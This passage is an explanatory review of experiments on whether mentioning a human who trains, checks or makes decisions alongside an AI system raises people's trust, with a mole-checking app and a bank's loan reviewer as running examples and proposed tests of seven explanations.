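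A lower rating doesn't always change what people do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story with either a human or an AI label. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were as willing to pay money or do work to read the rest. Unlike Zhang and Gosline's imaginary sellers, these participants had real incentives.

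Labels also didn't change how persuasive messages were in an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*. Participants read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. The messages changed their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief in them doesn't explain the result.

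Source labels may affect what people say about a text more than how they respond to it. The evidence is still thin, because the studies also differ in many other ways. If labels do work this way, people may rate a system higher when it has a human reviewer but not rely on it much more.

### Labels that name a human and an AI together

The closest comparison for the mole app is *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), in which 2,280 people read scenarios about patients obtaining medical advice. Everyone read identical information, but the stated source was an AI, a human physician, or a human and an AI together.

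Reis and colleagues found that people rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a human. They were also less willing to follow it. The University of Würzburg quotes the researchers as saying that trust in diagnoses and treatment recommendations is very important for successful treatment.

Both comparisons that Reis and colleagues emphasise use the physician alone as the standard, so they measure the effect of adding an AI to a doctor. They don't show whether adding a doctor to an AI helps, as in the mole app's sentence. Advice from a doctor and an AI could receive lower ratings than advice from a doctor alone and still receive higher ratings than advice from an AI alone.

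The wording of the mixed label also matters. On a poster about the study, the label is "Human utilizing AI", which suggests that a doctor writes the advice using AI as a tool. Reis and colleagues also describe the mixed case as AI under the supposed supervision of physicians, which suggests that a doctor checks the AI's advice. The result for one arrangement may not apply to the other.

Altay and Gilardi conclude from their second experiment that people assume full automation when the label "AI-generated" doesn't describe the human's part. They gave participants different definitions of the label. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, these ranged from a weak definition, in which the AI had only a limited role, to one in which the AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article. Skepticism was particularly strong when participants got that last definition or none, The Decoder reports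 in another article.

Inie's respondents, by contrast, assumed that the sleeper bus had a driver. The difference may be that "bus" suggests a driver, while "AI-generated" suggests that a machine did everything. A newspaper whose editors rewrite every AI draft could therefore lose as much trust from the label as one that publishes the drafts unread. Explaining what the editors do might recover some of that trust, which would not necessarily be a bias, because the explanation would correct a false assumption about how the newspaper works. Describing the mole app as "AI-powered" could similarly suggest that nobody reviews its results. Some of the benefit of "A doctor reviews each result" would then come from correcting that impression.

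## Ratings of a system when a human is said to train, check or control it

Someone reading about the mole app has only the description to judge, whereas readers of a labelled advert can also judge the advert itself. Researchers recreate this situation by writing several descriptions of the same system, changing the human's role in each, and comparing how people rate them. In most of these experiments, ratings were higher when a human was involved, though usually not by much, and in some they didn't change.

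### Training the system

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) varied seven features of a decision at once. Each participant read about two decisions, one on how long a convicted person would spend in prison and one on what a meal service would send a customer. Six sentences explained how each decision would be made. In the sentence about training, some participants read that "a team of data scientists" had created the AI model, and others read that it was "built automatically, without human intervention". In another sentence, either the AI made the final decision or a judge or chef made it with the AI's help.

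The seven features make 128 combinations, and 320 people from Mechanical Turk gave each combination five ratings in total. They rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed with statements about the process. The table gives the average trustworthiness rating for five of the features. Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that a feature accounts for after allowing for the other features.

| What changed | Trustworthiness | Partial η² |
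|---|---|---|
| From automatic training to training by data scientists | 2.1 → 2.3 | 0.02 |
| From the AI deciding to a judge or chef deciding with its help | 2.2 → 2.3 (not significant) | below 0.01 |
| From a model nobody can interpret to one people can examine | 2.1 → 2.4 | 0.07 |
| From no information on training data and accuracy to some | 2.0 → 2.4 | 0.10 |
| From a prison sentence to a meal plan | 2.0 → 2.4 | 0.08 |

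Saying that a human trained the system raised the trust rating by 0.2 points, just over a quarter of a standard deviation. It also raised ratings of technical competence from 2.3 to 2.6. But trust rose about twice as much when information about the training data and the model's accuracy was available.

The questionnaire exaggerates that last result. One of its four statements about trustworthiness was that the decision maker needs more information about how the model was trained and tested. People who had just read that there would be no such information could hardly disagree. But they also liked the process less, on a scale with no such statement, so that statement can't explain the whole result.

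Ashoori and Weisz reported that human training raised trustworthiness only when the AI also made the decision. If a judge or chef had the final say, it made no difference who had trained the model. They conclude that people want a human involved in either the training or the decision. If so, one human would be enough, but the evidence is weak. The p-values are 0.04 and 0.05, and seven features form 21 pairs that could have interacted, so about one pair should reach that level by chance. The pattern recurs on three of the four scales, but the same people used all four to rate the same scenarios.

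The wording also makes it hard to know what people liked about human training. "A team of data scientists" suggests expertise, while "without human intervention" may suggest that nobody was paying attention. One participant trusted the data scientists "to know what they're doing". Another thought they might mean well but would make errors because they are human. Ashoori and Weisz point out that automatic methods can produce models as good as data scientists' or better, but the participants had no accuracy figures to compare.

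Liu (2021) tested how 491 people responded to a website falsely presented as an AI system that either detected fake news or assessed personality. The system's rules were described as either made by humans or learned by a machine. People felt less like they were dealing with a social being when the rules were machine-learned, and this was associated with more uncertainty and less trust. Explanations reduced the uncertainty and raised trust.

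Liu assigned the type of rules at random, but not the feelings that followed, so the claim that one feeling led to the next is an inference. The participants also used the website before rating it, so their trust was not purely initial, though they had little time to learn how well the system worked.

### Checking the output

Aoki's 2021 experiment, reported in *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"*, is probably the closest to the mole app's extra sentence. Aoki studied public trust in nursing care plans that officials draw up with the help of AI, with and without an assurance that humans remain in the decision loop, and concludes that the assurance matters for public trust in AI. A promise that humans remain involved is more definite than a general claim that a system is human-centred, but it still leaves open how carefully those humans look at a plan.

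In a study of content moderation, by contrast, people trusted an AI as much as they trusted humans. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, had 676 people judge how a platform classified posts for hate speech and suicidal thoughts. The platform attributed the classifications to an AI, to humans or to both.

An average like this can hide opposite reactions. Molina and Sundar found that trust depended on what people thought of when AI was mentioned. In Penn State's account of the experiment, Molina suggests stressing human involvement to people with a low opinion of AI moderation, and the machine's accuracy to people with a high one. Conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation, which the researchers think may come from distrust of the mainstream media and social media companies. A human reviewer gives people who suspect human moderators of bias a reason to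 trust the platform less.

The study was also too small to rule out a small effect. With about 225 people for each source, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of at least a quarter of a standard deviation. Human training produced a gain of about that size in Ashoori and Weisz's experiment, and this study could easily have missed a slightly smaller one. Participants also learned whether the platform had flagged a post, so they were judging a system together with one of its decisions.

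People seem to care more about a human check in medicine. In an experiment with 3,000 US adults, participants repeatedly chose between two diagnostic visits that differed in six features, including the AI's performance, the presence of a clinician and the quality of the training data, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*. The University of Michigan's *The algorithm will see you now?* (2026) reports that the presence of a clinician raised the likelihood of choosing a visit with a medical AI by 18.4%. The AI's performance mattered more. Medical Laboratory Observer's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) gives the gain as 32.5% for an AI that did at least as well as a medical professional.

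These reports don't make clear whether 18.4% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. When people must choose one of two visits, the average visit has a 50% chance of being chosen. If half of the visits included a clinician, a relative increase would mean that people chose about 54% of the visits with a clinician and 46% of those without. A difference in percentage points would mean about 59% and 41%, a much stronger preference.

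Each figure is an average over AIs of different quality, and a patient has good reason to want a clinician next to a mediocre one. The visits where the AI already outperformed specialists would be a better test of whether people overvalue the clinician. If the clinician added just as much appeal there, people would probably want her for some reason other than catching errors, such as having someone to talk to or hold responsible.

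### Making the decision

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) varied how much of a public decision a human makes. Their 1,598 American participants read about a police force choosing which areas to patrol, a school choosing its pupils and an immigration office choosing where to settle refugees. Each decision rested on an estimate, such as a refugee's chance of finding a job in a given place. Each participant read about the same human role in all three settings. They rated the fairness of the procedure and the accuracy of the estimate from 1 to 7, without learning how any case turned out.

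| Who makes the decision | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A computer, and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |
| A human, who usually relies on the computer's assessment alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| A human, who always analyses the case as well as the computer | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human, without a computer | 4.89 | 4.90 |

People rated the procedure fairest when a human and a computer both analysed every case. Their ratings did not differ significantly between officials who worked without a computer and officials who mostly followed one. Perceived fairness therefore doesn't simply rise with the human's share of the work.

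A company could truthfully write "a human makes the final decision" about both of the mixed procedures, but people who learned what the human did rated them differently. Compared with full automation, a human who usually relied on the computer raised fairness ratings by 0.20 points, and a human who analysed every case raised them by 0.56. So people care how much work the human does when the description includes it. "A doctor reviews each result" leaves this out, and readers may picture a doctor analysing every case carefully.

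Expected accuracy explains much of the preference for a human with a computer over a human alone. It doesn't explain the low rating of full automation, because people expected the computer alone to be about as accurate as the human alone and still considered it less fair. They may have wanted someone who could listen to them or answer for the decision, which is one reason not to treat fairness ratings as trust ratings.

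The smaller gaps are less certain than the large one. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach calculate that groups of 400 could reliably detect a difference of 0.27 points at a lenient significance threshold, and present this as support for their results. The difference between full automation and a mostly passive human is smaller than that, at 0.20 points. However, each person gave three ratings, which adds some precision, and the difference remained significant in an analysis that accounted for the repeated ratings.

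Adding a computer to a careful official raised ratings in this experiment, whereas Reis and colleagues found that adding an AI to a doctor lowered them. The kind of decision may explain the difference, since patients may want personal attention that people don't expect in the planning of police patrols. Participants in the fairness experiment also read that the human would always do a separate analysis. Reis and colleagues' description, "Human utilizing AI", didn't include this detail, and readers may have imagined a doctor who relies on the software instead of their own judgment.

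Earlier studies that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review also had mixed results. Simmons found no difference in how fair 600 people considered bail decisions made by a judge with or without a computer program. Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students considered an algorithm fairer than a human committee for university admissions. Nagtegaal found that public employees preferred human decisions for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic ones for simpler tasks.

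Giving reasons for an automated decision can make it seem fairer, as involving a human can. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested different ways of giving reasons for public decisions with 4,250 participants. Reasons raised the perceived fairness of both human and automated decisions, but reasons that were specific enough to the person's case helped automated decisions more, largely closing the fairness gap between the two.

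In all of these experiments, the human involved is someone other than the user. Nguyen (2023) gave control to the user in a small experiment reported in *Trust and Algorithmic Decision Making*, a paper in an undergraduate journal. In it, 120 American adults imagined using a self-driving car, an automatic pilot, a spell checker and a film recommender. One group could influence the systems a great deal, another had limited influence, and a third had none.

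People without control trusted the systems less than those with limited or high control. Trust did not differ significantly between limited and high control, and Nguyen suggests that extra control may bring diminishing gains. But the descriptions of limited and high control made people feel almost equally in control, with average ratings of 3.87 and 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for the group without control. It isn't surprising, then, that these two groups had similar levels of trust.

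Nguyen also found that people trusted the spell checker and film recommender more than the car and the automatic pilot (3.85 against 3.35), though everyone rated the riskier systems first, which may have contributed to the difference. Control over a car is also quite unlike a doctor's review, because a driver who can brake knows how well she brakes, while a patient knows very little about how well an unnamed doctor checks photos.

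### A general text about AI

Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, found that a "human-centred" description had almost no effect on trust. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't adjust them to the results. Each of 280 Italian participants read one of three texts before rating six imaginary AI applications: a "human-centred" text, a technical one about what AI systems can do, or a recipe for tiramisu. The applications covered medicine, insurance and personal relationships. In each area, one made recommendations and the other generated something new, such as a diet plan.

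The choice of text had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.20). Guidi and colleagues had expected the human-centred text to help most in medicine and relationships, where people might miss a human touch, but found no evidence of this (p = 0.91). People trusted systems most in insurance, slightly less in medicine and much less in relationships. They also trusted recommendation systems more than generative ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

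This null result is fairly precise for at least one of the questions. People's average rating of how willing they would be to follow the system was 4.25 after the human-centred text and 4.30 after the recipe, each with a standard error of about 0.09. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about 0.2 points on the 7-point scale from the human-centred text.

But the human-centred text covered the history of AI and its main innovations, and did not say that a person would check or control any of the six applications. Guidi and colleagues conclude that brief descriptions may not be enough to change people's attitudes. Their experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because its texts were background reading about AI in general. A sentence about who checks your result is also brief, but it gives you a specific reason to expect fewer errors.

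### Why the results differ

The results fit fairly well with the idea that a specific assurance raises ratings but a general narrative doesn't. However, Molina and Sundar named the moderators specifically and found no average difference, and only Guidi and colleagues tested a general narrative, on a different subject. A proper test would compare a vague text about human-centred AI with a precise sentence about a human reviewer, for the same system.

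A difference in what the comparison group reads may be more important. Ashoori and Weisz's participants read that the model came about "without human intervention", Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's read that no human could override the computer, and Nguyen's low-control group had no way to intervene. In all three experiments, some or all of the gain may come from people disliking a system that explicitly excludes humans. Companies rarely write that humans are excluded. The mole app's short description doesn't mention a doctor, and some readers may imagine one, like the driver on Inie's bus. If they do, an experiment that compares "a doctor reviews each result" with "no doctor sees your result" will find a bigger difference than the company would get by adding the first sentence to its description.

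There is less evidence that high stakes make the human more important. Ashoori and Weisz found much lower trust when the AI's output affected a prison sentence. But having a human train the AI or make the decision did not consistently affect trust more for prison sentences than for meal plans. Some participants wanted a judge for reasons that nobody gave for wanting a chef, such as empathy or the chance to ask for leniency. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a similar pattern of ratings in all three of their settings.

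The kind of task may matter more than the stakes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2018 experiment by Lee in which people considered algorithms less fair for tasks such as hiring and evaluating work, because they thought machines lacked intuition. This is consistent with Nagtegaal's result for tasks that are hard to quantify. Settling refugees and sentencing criminals have high stakes and also call for judgment about people, so a study that changes the stakes and the need for judgment together can't show which one matters.

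Some of the variation probably comes from what participants could compare. The medical study showed people two visits at once, so they could easily see that only one had a clinician. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants each saw only one human role. Choosing between two visits closely resembles a patient comparing two clinics, but most people who download an app read one description, and they may hardly notice a sentence that would have been decisive in a comparison. None of these researchers tested the same wording both alone and in a comparison, and the studies also differ in subject, so the size of this effect is unknown.

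Even within one experiment, whether people rate a system higher with a human involved can depend on what they are asked. Ashoori and Weisz found that people liked the process more when a human made the final decision (2.3 against 2.1), but considered it more reliable, meaning more consistent, when the AI decided (2.7 against 2.5). If the researchers had asked only about consistency, they would have reported algorithm appreciation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that researchers often defined trust incompletely or not at all.

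Participants in these studies did not generally expect the automated systems to be perfect. Ashoori and Weisz's participants gave the processes an average trustworthiness of only 2.2 out of 4, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's expected only moderate accuracy from the computer. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, write that people commonly assume a machine is perfect until they see it fail. If these participants had assumed that, a human reviewer would have had nothing to correct, and adding one should have had little or no effect on their ratings. The assumption may apply better to factory machines than to software that sentences people or predicts who will find work.

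### The experiments compared

The table lists the experiments by the human's role. The measures differ too much for their numbers to be comparable across rows.

| Human's role | Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Ashoori and Weisz | 320 people | Trustworthiness, 1–4 | 2.3 with human training, 2.1 without |
| Making the rules | Liu | 491 people | Trust, after contact with a website | Lower for machine-learned rules, by way of less social presence and more uncertainty |
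| Staying in the decision loop | Aoki | Online participants | Public trust in AI-aided care plans | Aoki concludes that the assurance matters |
| Moderating content | Molina and Sundar | 676 people | Trust in the moderation | No average difference between AI and humans |
| Accompanying a medical AI | University of Michigan | 3,000 people | Choice between two visits | 18.4% more likely with a clinician |
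| Making the final decision | Ashoori and Weisz | 320 people | Trustworthiness, 1–4 | No significant difference |
| Making public decisions | Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | 1,598 people | Fairness, 1–7 | 4.64 for a computer alone, 4.84 with a mostly passive human, 5.20 with a human who analyses every case |
| Controlling the system as its user | Nguyen | 120 people | Trust, 1–5 | Lower without control, no significant difference between limited and high control |
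| None, only a "human-centred" text | Guidi and colleagues | 280 people | Trust, 1–7 | No significant effect |

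## Why the mention of a human raises trust

Suppose a bank's software decides who gets a loan. One group of applicants reads only that. Three other groups also read one of these sentences:

- "An experienced loan officer reviews each decision and can change it."
- "A temporary worker with no training in lending reviews each decision and can change it."
- "An experienced loan officer reads each decision but can't change it."

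An experiment can include the second reviewer, even though no bank would advertise him. If one of these sentences raises trust, it may be because applicants expect fewer mistakes, but there are at least six other possible reasons. These seven explanations predict different reactions to the three reviewers, and only some of the explanations imply that applicants who trust the system more are mistaken about its accuracy.

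### The reviewer catches mistakes

Applicants may assume that the software is sometimes wrong and that a loan officer will notice and correct its errors. If so, mentioning an expert who can change decisions should raise trust. Mentioning an untrained worker should add little, and may even lower trust because he could overturn good decisions. Mentioning an expert who can't change anything should have no effect. This explanation requires only that people expect reviewers to catch errors, whether or not real reviewers catch many.

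It also predicts that the reviewer matters less when the software is better, so the best test would give readers the software's error rate and vary it.

No experiment has tested exactly why the mention of a human raises trust, but Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), show that accuracy only partly determines whether people prefer a human or a machine. They asked 201 people whether a doctor or a computer system should decide about a hypothetical operation that could save a child from lifelong paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him. When both had a 75% success rate, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer and the rest chose the doctor, whose failure rate was five times as high.

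Bigman and Gray also gave people only one decider to rate. Everyone read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, but raising the decider's own rate from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on how acceptable people found that decider. Accuracy seems to matter much more when people can compare two options, though the two versions also asked different questions, which may have contributed to the difference. An accuracy figure in the description of a single loan system might therefore increase trust less than the bank expects.

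Both versions compare a human with a machine. *Psychological Responses to and Acceptance of Medical AI*, a doctoral thesis (Han, 2026), also included a human and an AI working together. Participants read about a skin-cancer screening by a human, an AI or both. They trusted the human most, the combination less and the AI least. They also worried more about a missed cancer than about a false alarm, particularly when AI was involved.

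That worry suggests another test for the mole app. If people want a doctor to catch errors, their trust should rise more if the doctor rechecks only the "looks harmless" results than if the doctor rechecks only the warnings.

### The reviewer considers the individual case

An applicant whose income fell last year because she was caring for her father may fear that software will treat her like anyone else with a low income. Longoni and Bonezzi (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this concern "uniqueness neglect". In medicine, it is the worry that an AI is less able than a human to account for a patient's unique characteristics and circumstances.

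Here an untrained worker could help almost as much as an expert, because anyone can understand why a carer earned less. But a reviewer who can't change the decision wouldn't help, however well she understood the carer's situation.

Longoni and Bonezzi found that resistance to medical AI was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the care was for others or was described as personalised. Uniqueness neglect would predict all three results.

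The comparison between oneself and others is the most useful of these for separating the explanations. An AI that makes many mistakes is as bad for a stranger as for oneself, so a fear of errors shouldn't disappear when the patient is someone else, though people may take less care over a stranger's treatment. Evidence from the word "personalised" is more ambiguous, because personalised care also sounds more accurate.

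In another study, resistance disappeared when the AI supported a human provider's decision instead of replacing it. This result doesn't isolate uniqueness neglect as the cause of the resistance, because a physician who makes the decision can consider the patient's circumstances and also correct errors, explain herself and take the blame.

Summaries of the research describe the physician's role differently. In an article from NYU Stern, Bonezzi recommends having physicians "verify and endorse" an AI's recommendations. Harvard Business School Publishing's *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don't Patients Trust It?* (2019) reports that people are comfortable with medical AI if a physician makes the final decision. A physician can endorse a recommendation after a glance, so evidence about physicians who make the decision may not apply when they only endorse the AI's.

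Han modelled the skin-cancer experiment on this research and found a weaker effect. People trusted the combination of human and AI more than the AI alone, but less than a human alone. Willingness to use the service differed only between the human alone and the AI alone, so adding a human to the AI didn't clearly make people more willing to use it. Participants were also more likely to want a second opinion after a diagnosis that involved AI, even when a human had taken part. Han concludes that adding a human reviewer may not be enough to address patients' concerns.

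### A machine shouldn't make moral decisions

Some people may think that a machine should not make certain decisions, even if it makes them well. Bigman and Gray argue that people expect anyone who makes a moral decision to have a mind that can both think and feel. A human reviewer has such a mind, so people find the process more acceptable when she has the final say.

If this is right, people should object to the machine even when they know its decision turned out well. In one experiment, the child's operation succeeded, but people still considered it less acceptable for HealthComp than for Dr. Jones to have made the decision (2.71 against 3.43 out of 5). In another, a military computer or a colonel ordered a missile strike. Across successful and failed strikes, people rated the computer at 1.90 and the colonel at 3.53, and the gap wasn't significantly smaller when the strike succeeded.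 These ratings measure whether people thought the decider should have such a role, which isn't the same as trust.

More people accepted the machine when it only gave advice. Of 100 people, 64 wanted Dr. Jones to decide with HealthComp's advice, 32 wanted him to decide alone, and 4 wanted HealthComp to decide. But they were not offered the arrangement in the loan example, where the computer decides and a person checks its decisions. People may also object to a machine that only advises. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four experiments by Myers and Everett (2025), with 2,604 participants, on AI systems that advise people on ethical decisions. Participants were especially wary of utilitarian advice, which aims for the greatest overall good.

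If this explanation is right, either reviewer who can change the loan decision should raise trust, since both have minds. The expert who can't change it should not, because the software still decides. The effect may be small unless applicants see lending as a moral matter, as they might if a family would lose its home after a refusal.

### What a mediation analysis can't show

Bigman and Gray's evidence that people object to the machine's lack of a mind is mostly correlational. They asked participants how much each decision-maker could think and feel, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap between human and machine. In this method, called mediation analysis, researchers randomly assign a cue, such as "doctor" or "computer", measure a belief and the final rating, and estimate how much of the cue's effect passes through the belief.

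The weakness, as in Liu's experiment, is that the researchers assign the cue at random but not the belief. People who approve of a decider for some other reason may also rate its mind more generously, and the researchers would then mistake a result of approval for its cause. Ratings of mind can depend on more than how the decider is described. In the missile experiment, people who read the same description saw more mind in the decider when the strike succeeded than when it failed (2.89 against 2.56).

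A better test is to change people's belief about whether the machine can feel. Bigman and Gray had 240 people listen to a system called HealthComp. For half of them, it spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions. For the others, it spoke in an expressive voice and said it could feel. The expressive version raised ratings of its capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but acceptance rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be chance.

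A mediation analysis of the same data nevertheless found significant effects through perceived mind. Its coefficients imply that the expressive version raised acceptance by about 0.56 points through perceived mind, while its other effects lowered acceptance by about 0.42. Bigman and Gray suggest that people find an emotional machine unnerving, and that this cancelled out the gain. But there may have been no gain, if the link between perceived mind and acceptance wasn't causal. The experiment can't settle this, partly because even the expressive HealthComp didn't seem very capable of feeling.

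Longoni and Bonezzi also used mediation analysis in one study. Their case is stronger because resistance disappeared in other studies when they changed the description or the patient.

### The process treats people as more than numbers

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) examines how fair people consider decisions about promotions, layoffs and bonuses. It argues that people expect an algorithm to reduce workers to what it can measure and to ignore the context. Its decisions therefore seem to be based on less accurate information, which makes them seem unfair. A human reviewer could raise trust by considering what the algorithm leaves out.

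This resembles uniqueness neglect, but it is about whether a procedure is fair to everyone, so it should also matter to people whom the decision doesn't affect. In the first experiment, 199 people read about a company they had no connection with, which was promoting or laying off half of its workers. They rated the fairness of the process at 4.92 out of 7 when managers chose the workers and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (7.5 against 6.0), but that it gave less weight to things like leadership and attitude.

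The second experiment is more informative because it changed the factors directly. Newman and colleagues showed 1,654 university employees a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Either a human resources team or an algorithm ran the process. The decisions were based on either measurable factors, such as hours worked, or qualitative ones, such as leadership skills.

| | Average fairness, 1–7 |
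|---|---|
| Human resources team | 3.52 |
| Algorithm | 3.35 |
| Qualitative factors | 3.58 |
| Measurable factors | 3.30 |

Considering qualitative factors made the process seem fairer, and this mattered somewhat more than whether an algorithm or a team ran it. But it didn't help the algorithm significantly more than it helped the team. This suggests that people don't object to algorithms only because they expect them to ignore qualities like leadership. If that were the only reason, describing an algorithm that considers leadership should have narrowed the gap between the algorithm and the team.

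Newman and colleagues think people still doubted that an algorithm could put these qualities in context. In a later experiment with 197 students, either an algorithm or a manager evaluated the same sales figures and videos in which employees explained their year. Students still expected the algorithm to handle context worse. The evidence that this belief lowered fairness ratings again comes from mediation analysis. Some employees in the university experiment may also have doubted that software can measure leadership at all, in which case the description didn't change their belief as intended.

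For the loan example, a more important question is whether a reviewer helps when the software decides first. Newman and colleagues predicted that people would judge a mixed process by whether people or the algorithm did most of the deciding. They gave each of 189 participants one of four descriptions of how a company set bonuses: an algorithm alone, an algorithm whose results staff could adjust by up to 10%, staff who could consult an algorithm, or staff alone. Participants saw the two processes led by staff as fairer than the two led by an algorithm.

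They conclude that letting a reviewer adjust an algorithm's results doesn't stop the process from seeming unfair. The experiment doesn't establish that, because they report no direct comparison between the adjustable algorithm and the algorithm alone. With fewer than 50 people per description, such a comparison would reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation. The 10% limit on adjustments also gives this reviewer less power than a loan officer who can reverse a refusal.

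If Newman and colleagues are right, the expert and the untrained worker should each raise trust only a little, because the software still makes the first decision. A good test would keep the same loan officer and software but vary whether she reviews the software's decision or decides first and then consults the software.

### Someone can answer for the decision

When a loan officer is involved in an automated lending decision, a rejected applicant can ask her for reasons, complain about her and perhaps get her into trouble. Applicants may trust the system more because someone has to justify the decision, or because they expect a person with something to lose to take more care.

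The expert should raise trust most, since she can explain the decision and is responsible for it. The untrained worker can take the blame, but his explanations may be poor. The powerless expert can't correct the software's errors, but her accountability might still raise trust a little if she has to explain its decisions to applicants.

Researchers could test whether a reviewer's accountability raises trust by describing the same reviewer twice, with the same skill and authority, and changing only whether applicants can contact her and complain about her. They would also need to state the same accuracy in both versions, because readers may expect an accountable reviewer to be more careful.

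The evidence on accountability is indirect. Henning and Langenbach found that specific reasons largely closed the fairness gap between human and automated decisions, which suggests that some people want an explanation more than they want a human. If so, the software could provide part of what they want from the reviewer.

People may also overestimate what a human's explanation tells them. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, trace resistance to medical AI to people finding algorithms hard to understand and falsely believing they understand how human doctors decide. A loan officer could therefore make a process feel easier to understand, even if applicants know no more about why she refused them.

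Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* describes work by Bigman, Gray and colleagues on how people hold robots responsible. If applicants are willing to blame the software, they may feel less need for a person to blame. But a bank can't discipline or dismiss software as it can a loan officer.

### Someone has made an effort

People sometimes value a thing more because a person put effort into it. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) found that people were more attracted to products described as handmade, partly because they felt the products contained love. *Algorithms and Authenticity* (Jago, 2019) found that people consider work less authentic when an algorithm does it. The personal note in a Stitch Fix box may appeal to customers for similar reasons.

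A loan decision is very different from a handmade gift, but an applicant might feel better about a bank that paid someone to read her file, and that feeling might raise her rating of the system. If so, all three reviewers should raise trust, including the one who can't change anything.

The powerless reviewer also provides the best test of whether readers value effort itself. Researchers could tell some readers that she spends twenty minutes on each file and others that she spends twenty seconds. Her extra time can't make the bank's decisions more accurate, so higher trust in the twenty-minute group would suggest that readers value the effort. With a reviewer who can change decisions, the same result might just mean that readers expect her to find more errors.

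### People prefer humans

The last explanation is that people favor humans, whatever the human does. *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion* (Morewedge, 2022) proposes that people judge themselves and other humans too favorably, and that they sometimes choose a human even when this leaves them worse off. This can happen even if they don't dislike algorithms. Morewedge expects this preference in some situations, such as when people feel their identity is threatened, but in fewer than a general aversion to algorithms would imply.

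The simplest form of this explanation predicts that all three reviewers will raise trust by about the same amount. It fits the respondent in Inie's survey who trusted "human based recommendations" even though the humans were only other diners. Zhang and Gosline tried to isolate this preference in their test of the quality prime, but their readers may have been responding to expertise.

A better test would replace the human reviewer, who can't change decisions, with a second computer program that also reads each decision and can't change it. If the human raises trust and the program doesn't, readers are responding to more than the idea of a second check. Telling them that the human only glances at each file would help rule out the possibility that they trust the system more because of the effort they think the human puts in.

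People don't prefer humans for every task. Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, had volunteers guess whether the next card in a sequence would be higher or lower than the last. Some received suggestions supposedly from earlier participants, and others received suggestions supposedly from an AI. Volunteers followed the AI's suggestions more often and said they believed them more, although its suggestions were right only by chance. The earlier participants had no special skill, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have reacted to an expert, but it is evidence against the idea that mentioning any human is enough to raise trust.

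Preferences also vary from person to person. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) discusses an experiment in which people chose between healthcare providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. On average, automation lowered preference for a provider by about 30 points on the study's scale, but the standard deviation was 52 points. If preferences followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the automated provider at the same accuracy and price.

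They stress that people weigh the type of provider against other factors and will accept an AI if it is sufficiently better. Antoniou wanted to learn whether people prefer human answers because of beliefs about ability or because they simply dislike choosing algorithms, but found no systematic preference for human answers.

### The three reviewers compared

The table shows whether each explanation predicts that people will trust software more with a reviewer than without one, and when that added trust would come from misjudging accuracy.

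| Reason for the added trust | Expert who can change decisions | Untrained worker who can change decisions | Expert who can't change decisions | Is it a mistake about accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching mistakes | Rise | Little change or a fall | No change | Yes, if she improves the results less than people expect |
| Considering the individual case | Rise | Rise | No change | Yes, if people expect better decisions and don't get them |
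| Having a mind fit for moral decisions | Rise | Rise | No change | No |
| Treating people as more than numbers | Small rise | Small rise | No change | Yes, if what she adds doesn't make decisions more accurate |
| Answering for the decision | Rise | Smaller rise | Small rise if she has to explain it | No, unless people expect accountability to reduce errors |
| Making an effort | Rise | Rise | Rise | Only if people take effort as a sign of accuracy |
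| Being human | Rise | Rise | Rise | Only if people overestimate what humans can do |

None of these studies compared all three reviewers. The expert who cannot change the system's output would be especially useful for detecting human-involvement bias, because any rise in the accuracy people expect would be unjustified. If she raises people's trust but not the accuracy they expect, they may value an explanation, her effort or a human presence.

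Researchers would have to check that readers had understood her role, since many might assume that she can report errors to someone who can fix them. Bigman and Gray asked participants who had made the decision and excluded those who answered wrongly, and a similar question would work here. If trust did not rise, the result would be harder to interpret, because the words "can't change it" may annoy readers and cancel out any benefit.

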